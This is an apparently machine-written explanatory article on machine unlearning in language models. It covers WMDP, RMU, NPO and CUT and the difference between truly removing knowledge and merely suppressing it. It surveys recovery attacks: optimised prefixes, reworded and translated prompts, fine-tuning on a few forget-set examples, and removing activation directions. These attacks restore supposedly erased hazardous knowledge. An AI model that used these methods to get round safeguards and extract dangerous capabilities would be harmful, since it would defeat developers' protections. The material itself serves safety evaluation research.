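# Mechanistic unlearning and guarantees that a behaviour has been removed from an AI model

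## Machine unlearning and the parts of a guarantee

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove the effect of chosen data, a body of knowledge or a behaviour. The most direct way to get such a model is to take the unwanted material out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often too expensive for today's large models. Most of the field therefore looks for cheaper ways to change the existing model.

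Research on machine unlearning grew out of two separate concerns. The older one is the deletion of personal data. A company that erases a customer's record from its database still holds every model it trained on that record. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, named this problem and solved it for some simple systems. They rewrote several learning algorithms so that the model depended on its training records only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts that record's share from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method does not work for large language models, because they cannot be recomputed from a small number of sums.

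The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied to companies since May 2018, added legal pressure for unlearning by giving people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read that right as also covering models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers have not settled this.

The newer reason for unlearning is to remove dangerous capabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find wordings that get past the refusal. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge cannot disclose it, however the request is worded. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, instead consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a model that has lost a dangerous capability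 may rebuild it from the harmless knowledge it keeps.

### Three kinds of target

The target is what the model is supposed to lose. It may be a training record, such as a web page with one person's phone number on it, or a body of knowledge, such as advanced virology, which the model learned from thousands of papers. It may also be a behaviour, such as inserting a security flaw into code only when the request contains a certain phrase. Cao and Yang had already considered a similar case, in which attackers plant samples in a malware detector's training data and the detector has to forget them before anyone can trust it again.

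Most unlearning requests for language models concern particular passages of text, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). These requests are also the easiest to specify, because anyone can check whether a passage is in the training data. Knowledge is harder to specify because it has no clear boundary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the field's terminology, ask whether a model that has unlearned that Paris is the capital of France should also lose the fact that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his plots, quotations from his books, or discussion of the films. Hidden behaviours can also be hard to specify, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot write down examples of what the model should stop doing.

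For this reason Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for the removal of records. They argue that only this task has a fixed standard of success, which is a reference model that went through the same training without the records in question. They imagine a developer who trained a model on somebody else's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission and must now make it unlearn them. If the model stops answering those problems but keeps the mathematical skill it gained from them, it would pass a test on the original problems but fail a comparison with the reference model.

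Common usage nonetheless covers all three targets, but the objection still applies. When the target is a body of knowledge, the reference model would be one that never saw the texts that teach it, and somebody has to decide which texts those are. Bogen and colleagues describe how the model can reconstruct the content if the developer removes too little, and how it loses things nobody meant to remove if the developer removes too much. Even exact deletion guarantees less than it seems to. A developer could remove every page containing a given phone number, retrain from scratch, and still find that the model can produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

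### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

In practice, developers specify the target with examples. A forget set represents what the model should lose, and a retain set represents what it should keep. The forget set can be the target itself if the target is a record, but it can only be a sample of a subject like virology, and developers hope the model will lose the rest of the subject too. The same problem can arise with personal data. *PrivUn* (2026) considers a company that knows only some of the private records in its training data and wants to remove the influence of all of them.

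Most methods then adjust the model's weights, written θ, to make a sum of two terms as small as possible. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the general form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; forget set) + λ · L_retain(θ; retain set)

The forget loss gets smaller as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss gets larger as the model gets worse on the retain set, or processes it less like the original model did. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. Its value means little apart from the model and the losses. After a search over settings, Li and colleagues used 5,000 for one model and 7 for another. The formula does not include the reference model. Developers usually could not include it because, as *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) notes, real deployments have neither the full training data nor a retrained model to compare with.

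The choice of retain set gets less attention than it should. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) observes that researchers usually choose it more freely than the forget set, often from general-purpose text. Li and colleagues used encyclopaedia articles. After unlearning, the college biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but its score on an ordinary virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The encyclopaedia text did not separate introductory virology from the hazardous kind, so the model lost both.

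The same group built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test that much of this literature relies on. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 questions; an earlier version had 4,157. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The scoring takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most likely, so a model gets no credit for merely refusing in conversation.

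WMDP is deliberately a proxy, because publishing a list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. To check that the proxy tracks the hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models had about the same accuracy on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy, but only for one unlearning method. Multiple-choice questions also cannot measure whether a model can plan or carry out anything, and Li and colleagues warn that WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety.

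### What a transformer consists of

Much of the debate about removal concerns where in a model the target is located. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads from this vector and adds something to it.

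A layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately and consists of many neurons; each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a contribution of its own in return. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x:

x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the model converts x into a probability for every possible next token. Because the parts only add to the stream, a researcher can ask how much a particular head or neuron contributed to an answer.

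A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, including the residual stream. Someone who has the weights can compute all the activations and can also train the model further. A filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user changes neither the weights nor the activations.

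An unlearning method changes the weights, though its objective may refer to activations, as in CUT, the method in the first version of the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues took the activations for a prompt describing a novice in a hazardous field and subtracted those for a prompt describing an expert. The forget loss pushed the model's activations on hazardous text in the resulting direction, and the retain loss kept its activations on encyclopaedia text near their old values. They changed MLP weights in three neighbouring layers, which they chose by trial and error.

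Mechanistic unlearning would approach that last step differently, by first identifying the components that produce the target and then changing them. In behavioural unlearning, by contrast, both the training objective and the tests refer only to the model's outputs. CUT falls somewhere between the two because it works on the model's internals without first establishing what they do.

### What a guarantee has to state

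To turn a claim like "the model has forgotten virology" into a guarantee that others can check, a developer has to name the target, say what access an adversary has, give a bound, and state the assumptions or evidence behind it.

Access comes in three main levels. At the lowest, the adversary can only ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with their probabilities, like a customer of a commercial service. At the second, the adversary can also read the model's activations and search them for knowledge that never reaches the output. At the highest, the adversary has the weights and a budget for further training, measured in examples, training steps or computing time. Anyone who downloads an open model has this level of access. Customers of a service that offers fine-tuning (further training on their own data) have part of it, because they can train the model but can't see its weights.

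At that level, the claim has to specify the adversary's budget. With enough text and computing power, an adversary can teach virology to any model, including one never trained on the subject, so no developer can promise that a target will stay out of a model permanently. A developer can sensibly promise removal in a comparative sense, meaning that the weights give no more help in recovering the target than a reference model's weights would. If the model has stopped showing the target but its weights still give more help than the reference model's, the change is suppression.

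The bound sets how much of the target may be left. It might be a WMDP score within two points of chance, or a minimum number of training steps before the knowledge comes back. For certified unlearning, it is a proven limit on the statistical distance between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set. A lower score is not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model, which is the standard for unlearning, may still give partly correct answers about material it never saw, so a model that scores zero on that material doesn't match the standard.

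The easiest way to overstate a guarantee is to overlook its assumptions. A test result supports a guarantee only if the questions represent the whole target and no adversary will search harder than the testers did. A proof depends on mathematical conditions, and Bogen and colleagues warn that practical systems do not always meet them, in which case a method may still work tolerably but the guarantee no longer holds.

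CUT shows how much the level of access can matter. The claim is that a model treated with it does no better than chance on WMDP's computer-security questions. Zephyr-7B's score on them fell from 42.9% to 24.9% after unlearning, so the claim holds for plain questions. Li and colleagues also tested a larger model, Yi-34B, using an automated search for a string of characters that would force out an answer. The search got an answer from the original model within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. They ran the search on just two questions, one from biology and one from security, which is weak evidence for a claim about all possible wordings. The gibberish is also a little suspicious, since a model that had never read the material would more likely give a fluent wrong answer.

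To test access to internal states, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct option from the activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, layer by layer. Accuracy was only slightly above chance, so the claim holds so far, at least against probes this simple.

The claim about CUT fails once the adversary can train the model. Zephyr-7B proved hard to fine-tune on raw text, so Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr-7B was made from, and then trained the result on security text until the loss levelled off. Its performance on the security questions came back. They say that CUT does not prevent relearning in models with public weights. The claim may be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private and sells answers, but it is of very little use to one that publishes them.

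The experiment cannot show whether the training brought back old knowledge or taught it afresh. Li and colleagues name the retain corpus as the training text in one place and the forget set in another. The difference matters a lot because general programming text could hardly teach the answers from nothing, while text on attack techniques might. Li and colleagues also had no reference model to put through the same training. Without one, a quick recovery is consistent with suppression, but also with a model that learns security quickly from any starting point.

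What can a developer guarantee about removal, and against which adversary? And does knowing the mechanism behind the target make that guarantee any stronger?

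## Removing knowledge and hiding it

Li and colleagues presented unlearning as a way to remove hazardous knowledge from a model completely. In November 2026, two researchers looked inside 23 unlearned models, and most still seemed to contain the knowledge.

### Where the line runs

To make the comparison between an unlearned model and its reference model exact, let A be a recovery procedure, which is anything an adversary might do with a model to obtain the target: ask questions, read activations, train the model further, or combine these. Let s(A, θ) be the score on the target that A reaches when it starts from the weights θ. Unlearning has removed the target if

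s(A, θ_unlearned) ≤ s(A, θ_reference) + ε

for every procedure A within the adversary's access and budget. Here θ_reference stands for the weights of the reference model, and ε is a small tolerance that the developer has to state. The change is suppression if the model has stopped showing the target in ordinary use but at least one procedure within the budget breaks the inequality.

If a single procedure recovers the knowledge, the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Failed attempts to recover it don't prove removal, because a developer would have to rule out every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has thought of yet.

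Training a model to refuse is a clear case of suppression. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline questions about phishing, and it declines direct requests but writes a competent phishing email when someone asks for one as a scene in a play. A reference model that never read about phishing would do worse with the same prompt, so rewording the request, which takes no effort, is enough to violate the inequality.

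Now suppose the model's computation breaks down whenever it receives text about phishing, so it produces nonsense. Rewording the question does not help if it is still about phishing, and a probe may find nothing because the activations it reads are mostly noise. An adversary who can only ask questions or read activations might well mistake this change for removal. But someone who holds the weights can look for whatever produces the noise and undo it, and the model's knowledge of phishing is still in place, so at that level of access the change is also suppression.

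Unlearning is harder to judge when the model can infer what was deleted. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that a woman called Marta lives in Portugal, but the model retains the facts that Marta lives in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal. The model can still infer the deleted fact. Whether the unlearning failed depends on what the target was. If the target was one sentence in the training data that named the country, the reference model is trained on everything except that sentence. It still learns both facts about Porto and can infer the country, so the inequality holds and the developer has removed the sentence's effect. If the target was any knowledge of Marta's country, the reference model must not be able to infer it, so the developer still has to remove the influence of the texts that name her city. Barez and colleagues worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where a model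 rebuilds a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge. Deleting the original fact more precisely would not solve this problem, because the model infers the fact from other knowledge after every trace of it has been removed.

The strangest case is a model whose weights contain a copy of the target text, encrypted with a modern cipher whose key has been destroyed. The target is still there in the information-theoretic sense, since an adversary with unlimited computing power could try every key. But to any real adversary, the stored numbers are as useless as random ones. The weights give no more help than the reference model's, so the definition counts the target as removed.

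A definition that allowed no trace of the target in any form seems worse, though this one may appear to have a loophole. The stricter definition would reject weights that don't help anyone recover the target, and no one could ever check that a model met it. Whether the target counts as removed still depends on the budget and on nobody having the key. If the key is a phrase that somebody knows, the same weights hold a suppressed target. A hidden behaviour with a trigger phrase is similar, because anyone who knows the phrase can call up the behaviour at once, while others may never see it.

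### What common methods do to a model

The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training, using gradient ascent to adjust the weights so that the forget set becomes less probable instead of more probable. Deeb and Roger, in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describe the usual version, gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. They also tried training the model on wrong answers, by writing out each incorrect option of a multiple-choice question as a plain statement. A model trained this way might learn to say that the capital of Australia is Sydney without losing whatever connected Australia with Canberra, because the loss only requires it to make the wrong answers more likely.

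Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so training keeps pushing long after the text has become very unlikely, and the rest of the model suffers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method from 2024, is a way to make the push fade. It derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only rejected answers, and the forget set supplies them. For a prompt x and a forget text y, let r be the probability that the model now gives to y, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it:

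r = p_θ(y | x) / p_original(y | x)

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

The number β controls how soon the push fades. Differentiating the loss gives the same update as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so r = 1 and w = 1, and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As y becomes less likely, w falls towards zero. If β = 0.1 and each token in a 100-token passage has become half as likely as it was at the start, then r is 2^−100, r^β is 2^−10, and w is about 0.002, so the push has almost stopped.

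This makes training more stable, but the loss still depends only on output probabilities. Any change to the weights that lowers p_θ will lower the loss, whether it erases what the model knows or blocks the answer just before it comes out. NPO is therefore a clear example of behavioural unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that, in a test of NPO on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biology questions, the model was highly vulnerable to fine-tuning on samples from the forget set.

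Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead. Li and colleagues introduced it in the later version of the WMDP paper, in place of CUT. Where CUT took its direction from prompts about experts and novices, RMU uses a random one. The developer picks a layer, draws a random vector u of length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. Write h_θ(t) for the residual stream at that layer and token t, and h_original(t) for the same thing in the original model. The two terms are:

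L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖h_θ(t) − h_original(t)‖²

The number c sets the length of the target vector. Training drives the activations on hazardous text towards a single meaningless point and keeps those on other text where they were. It changes only a few neighbouring layers and leaves the weights of all the others as they were, even if they store hazardous knowledge.

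Together, the two terms train the model to act much like a switch. It has to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text and add a large fixed vector to the stream when the text is hazardous. Later layers rescale the stream before they read from it, so a large addition shrinks everything else. If the added vector is ten times as long as the rest of the stream and points in an unrelated direction, the rest shrinks to about a tenth of its usual size after rescaling. A reference model would have no such switch and would process virology as ordinary text, though poorly.

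In a short 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai found that an RMU model floods its residual stream with junk when it reads hazardous text. When they removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered much but not all of its hazardous knowledge. They concluded that RMU works partly through this shallow mechanism, which explains much of the drop in score, and partly through a deeper one that keeps some knowledge out of reach even without the junk. It is unclear whether the deeper mechanism is real removal or interference that their clean-up missed.

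### Twenty-three unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked the same question of many more models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, they took published models that other groups had put through unlearning and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so a researcher can see both when its contribution has grown and what it adds. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

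The figures in circulation come from press accounts of the study. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on the 1,987 computer-security questions in WMDP. In the usual four-letter multiple-choice format, accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

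A model can pass the standard test and fail this one because the ranking only compares the four answers with each other, however unlikely they have all become. The model might give each answer a tiny probability and never write any of them, but still rank the correct one highest.

However, the results from the 14 models do not prove suppression. A reference model would probably also score above 25% on these questions, because wrong options often sound less plausible than right ones, and the questions the original model got right will include many that are easier to guess. Without a reference model's score on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the ranking comes from knowledge the model kept. The experiments on the models' internals are better evidence, and they suggest two different ways of hiding an answer.

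The methods that do best on the standard test disrupt the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap compare them to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, which here is any text about computer security. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on everything else. These neurons' output is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer, which is very nearly what RMU's loss trains the model to produce.

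Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and TAR (a method meant to withstand further training) work differently. The model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in the late layers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, these methods amplify neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times, or several hundred times for TAR. That would explain why, in Infobae's account, they damage the model's processing of other text as much as its processing of security text. One of these models may therefore score low partly because it has become worse at everything.

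Shone and Dunlap then tried to undo the changes. In some of the models, they reset a small group of neurons to their state before unlearning, and answers that had dropped down the ranking returned to first place. Resetting randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000, or roughly one in ten thousand.

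The reset neurons come from the original model, but it is unlikely that they stored the answers and so put the knowledge back. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), making a model lose a single fact usually took changes to many neurons (between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested, according to 凤凰网), so a few dozen could hardly store answers across a whole subject. The random control does not rule out this possibility, because randomly chosen neurons would not hold the answers anyway.

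The other result concerns K-FADE and CUT (presumably the CUT of the first WMDP paper). Unlearning had shifted both models' activations on security questions in one overall direction. Shone and Dunlap removed that direction and changed nothing else. The share of questions on which the models ranked the correct answer first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%, according to 凤凰网. A single direction is a list of a few thousand numbers and cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must still have been in the unlearned weights. This is strong evidence, even without a reference model, that these two methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

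In the remaining nine models, the correct answer did not come first on most of the questions. Some may have lost the knowledge, some may have been damaged generally enough to scramble the ranking, and some may still contain the answers in a form that comparing probabilities does not detect. Infobae also notes that the study measured whether models recognise correct answers, not whether they could help someone carry out an attack.

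Developers train on a forget set of security texts but test on questions about the whole subject, many of which the forget set doesn't cover. A method that erased exactly what those texts teach would leave the rest of the subject alone and do badly on the test. Disrupting methods do well on this standard test because they act as a switch that reacts to anything resembling security text, so they affect answers to all the questions. In Infobae's account, Shone and Dunlap similarly conclude that a technique that really deleted the information might do poorly on today's tests. So a developer who picks the method with the lowest WMDP score may be selecting for suppression.

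### The argument for working on the mechanism

If a method can pass output tests by hiding knowledge, it seems natural to target the mechanism directly. In an early case for deeper removal, the 2023 post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper proposed that developers limit a model to the abilities its intended use requires and make it forget the rest so thoroughly that neither jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) nor fine-tuning can bring it back. Deeb and Roger want the information removed from the weights for a similar reason, and in their experiment, fine-tuning on some of the deleted facts brought back others. The full argument for mechanistic unlearning needs several premises, some less secure than others.

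The case for removing knowledge rather than hiding it assumes that some adversaries will do more than query the model, because the developer publishes the weights, has them stolen, or sells fine-tuning access. This assumption is hard to dispute for open models, but whether it holds for closed ones depends on the company.

The next premise is that training on outputs does not separate removal from suppression. This is logically true, because two models with the same outputs on the forget and retain sets have the same loss, whatever their weights contain. The argument also requires that training tends to produce suppression in practice. This is plausible because knowledge of a subject is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and the retain loss resists changes to them. A block near the output or a switch triggered by the topic disturbs much less. The 23 models support this,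 although they cover one subject and only the methods whose developers published a model.

More testing of a model's outputs cannot prove that knowledge has been removed. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes six models, each of which had unlearned one of three concepts by gradient ascent or by DPO. All six passed a check on their outputs, which required almost no overlap with the forgotten text and at least 80% of the original performance on retained material. An automated search for adversarial prompts then succeeded against the three DPO models at rates of 0.4, 0.8 and 0, and never against the gradient-ascent models. But it also never succeeded against the original models, which had not unlearned anything. A failed attack can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the attack was poor. Better tests will catch more cases of suppression, so developers should still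 want them.

The weakest premise is that the components behind the target can be found and separated from everything else. In the companion study, one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B helps the model produce "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove knowledge of hacking tools would also remove part of a harmless ability. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering the training data, can separate them cleanly. Shone and Dunlap found that facts, although spread out, can still be read from the neurons involved. This gives some reason to hope that a mechanism can be found, but less reason to hope that it can be removed without harm.

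Finally, the developer has to find all the relevant components. If the model has another route to the answer, editing the known one leaves the target recoverable, so the developer has only suppressed it, and with more work than other suppression methods take.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that an objective defined on outputs is not enough, not that a developer has to understand the mechanism. Retraining without the target data yields a reference model by definition, without anyone needing to know where anything is stored. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap themselves suggest separating dangerous information during training, because afterwards it may be too late to remove all of it. At present, the stronger reason to study mechanisms is diagnosis. Knowing which neurons changed can give researchers far stronger evidence that a model is hiding knowledge than a low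 score can give them that it isn't.

### Models that stay behind an interface

A company that never releases its model's weights may reasonably ask why it should care whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Its customers can only type questions and read answers. If no question elicits the target knowledge, the company has what it wanted, even if the knowledge survives in some middle layer.

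*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, accepts suppression by gradient ascent as adequate when the only threat is someone trying to extract copyrighted text through an interface. It asks for true forgetting where the knowledge is hazardous and adversaries may have access to the model, but says no current method reliably provides it. Under the definition above, a company can make an honest claim only for the lowest level of access. A method that disrupts the model's computation may work better there than refusal, because it can make the model fail on the whole topic however innocent the request looks, while refusal depends on the model recognising a bad request.

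The claim has to cover every question, but companies test a fixed list. According to the same survey, suppression works only against adversaries who do not adapt, and a competent attacker can be expected to get through a static set of prompts quickly. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models seemed to have forgotten information under standard tests, but not under changed questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though the typical rate was lower, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). These attacks used only questions, which is the access the company's claim assumes users have.

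The company should also ask what unlearning adds. If it only needs to suppress the knowledge, it can train the model to refuse and filter its answers, and neither affects the model's abilities on other subjects as much as a poor unlearning method might. Li and colleagues recommended unlearning because it was supposed to hold when other safeguards failed. A method that only hides the knowledge may still be a useful extra layer, particularly if it fails in different circumstances from the refusals and the filter. But it can't be the last line of defence that Li and colleagues described, and it gives little protection if the weights are stolen, since a thief can do everything to them that Shone and Dunlap did.

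## What recovery tests can and cannot show

A recovery test is an attempt to get back knowledge that a developer claims to have removed from a model. One success refutes the claim, but a failure is evidence only that the procedure used, and perhaps a few similar ones, can't recover the knowledge.

A model can pass a recovery test by guessing, because the test supplied the missing information, or because a careless scoring rule accepted a wrong answer. A model that never learned the target could do just as well in these ways, so such successes don't show whether unlearning left anything behind.

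### How much a low score leaves open

Take WMDP's 1,987 computer-security questions, each with four options, and suppose that an unlearned model gets 27% of them right. That is within two points of chance, and a developer might well report it as a success. If the model knows k of the answers and guesses the rest, the number it can expect to get right is

k + (1,987 − k) / 4

Setting this equal to 27% of 1,987, or about 536, gives k ≈ 53. So the score could come from a model that retains about 53 answers, or from one that retains none but can rule out one wrong option on about 477 questions. Ruling out an option raises the chance of a correct answer on each of those questions from a quarter to a third.

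Luck also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that guesses every answer will score within 1.9 percentage points of 25% in about 95 tests out of 100, so 27% is only just outside the range expected from guessing. A score of exactly 25% does not rule out some knowledge, because a model that knows about 40 answers could get that score with slightly unlucky guesses on the rest.

These calculations assume that the model's answers reflect its knowledge. If its computation fails on security text, it might choose option A every time, and its score would then be the share of questions whose correct answer is A. A model with such a low score can still have a great deal of knowledge, as with the 14 of Shone and Dunlap's 23 models that still favoured the right answers.

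Failed attacks have a similar arithmetic. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to extract a fact and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^300

If the true success rate is above about 1%, the probability that 300 independent attempts all fail is below 5%, so a tester who sees 300 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For n failed attempts, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is fairly large. A 1% rate is not very reassuring, because an adversary who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million failures without a success.

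The bound also holds only for the kinds of attempt that the tester sampled. A bound from 300 English rewordings of a question doesn't cover other languages or prompts optimised by a computer search, and adversaries have every reason to try prompts outside the tester's sample. If all 300 rewordings come from one template, they may not be independent either. Li and colleagues' automated search for a string that would force out an answer failed on both questions they tried. Even if we treat those questions as random draws, two failures only show that the success rate is below 78%.

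### Several tests of the same models

How much depends on the choice of test is clearest when researchers apply several to the same models. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this with three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the published RMU model. They made the second with NPO, and they trained the third with DPO to refuse questions on the hazardous topics, as a baseline for ordinary safety training. The original model got 64.4% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right. The unlearned and refusing models scored as follows, in per cent:

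| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

The tests suggest that RMU hid the knowledge about as shallowly as refusal training did. RMU looked the most thorough of the three methods when testers asked plain questions and examined the intermediate layers, but testers recovered the most knowledge from the RMU model in every other test. With some directions removed, it did as well as the original model.

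The NPO model resisted recovery better, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, had fallen from 58.1% to 52.1%, so some of its resistance may come from general damage. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design, fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models, including NPO.

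### Reworded questions

Rewording questions is the easiest kind of test to run and needs only the access an ordinary customer has. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods this way in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using the biology questions in WMDP. They recast the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant text before them. Accuracy barely changed for most methods. The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), where one kind of irrelevant text raised accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

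Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU and TAR remove knowledge robustly, but for RMU this appears to conflict with the table above. The conflict arises partly because they looked only at outputs and probabilities, and did not train the models or alter their activations. But the optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues used is also just text added to a question, although they needed the weights to find it. They searched for it on only six questions, and it raised RMU's accuracy over the whole set by 24 points. Jang and colleagues' tests therefore showed only that RMU is robust to the rewordings they tried, which do not cover all prompting.

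Judging by their own figures, RMU's low score may also understate its knowledge. Only 40% of its answers consisted of one of the four letters, as the test required, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues gave every other answer the score for guessing, 25%, which pulled the average down to about 30%. The questions that RMU answered in the required form may have been easier, but 40% is well above chance. Jang and colleagues allow that TAR's robustness may partly reflect a wider loss of ability, since it did worse than its base model on a short general test.

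*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), the study that Microsoft Research publicised on 30 November 2026, also used reworded questions and found recovery in up to 84.3% of tests. The researchers first fine-tuned a small Llama model on all of TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. They then made the model unlearn two of these authors, who account for 40 of the pairs.

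A second model rewrote each question in eight styles, such as role play or a claim of authority, giving 320 combinations for each unlearning method. When an attempt failed, it revised the prompt and tried again. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The average success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO (a method that also rewards plausible alternative answers) and 84.3% for RMU. The reported figure is the highest of these four averages. The success rate on the model before unlearning was 87.5%.

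Taken at face value, the judge's scores show that unlearning made almost no difference to someone willing to rephrase a question, but the judge may be unreliable. A member of Gupta's team checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had passed. In one, the model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this response 0.739. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores closely tracked the overlap in wording with the reference answer, but this is weak reassurance, because a wrong answer that repeats the phrasing of the question overlaps too.

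Retrying makes such errors matter more. If a judge wrongly passes one false answer in ten, a model that knows nothing has a 41% chance of at least one "success" in five independent tries. Gupta and colleagues give no attack score for a model that was never taught about the two authors, so we can't tell how much of the 84.3% would remain without any knowledge of them. The three RMU responses in the hand check also give little reason for confidence, because two revealed nothing and the third was a partial match on a question that already contained much of its answer.

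The example that Gupta and colleagues chose to illustrate recovery could also be a guess. The SimNPO model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author whose name suggests the answer. Other responses are much better evidence because nobody could guess them. The AltPO model's response mentioned the same author's Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. The study therefore shows that the knowledge was not removed from at least these two models, but it does not establish the rate at which the knowledge comes back.

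Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven other languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks, so a tester who had run only the translations would probably have reported that the unlearning had worked. The two leak rates are not directly comparable, because they measured leaks in the translated test by overlap in wording instead of using the judge.

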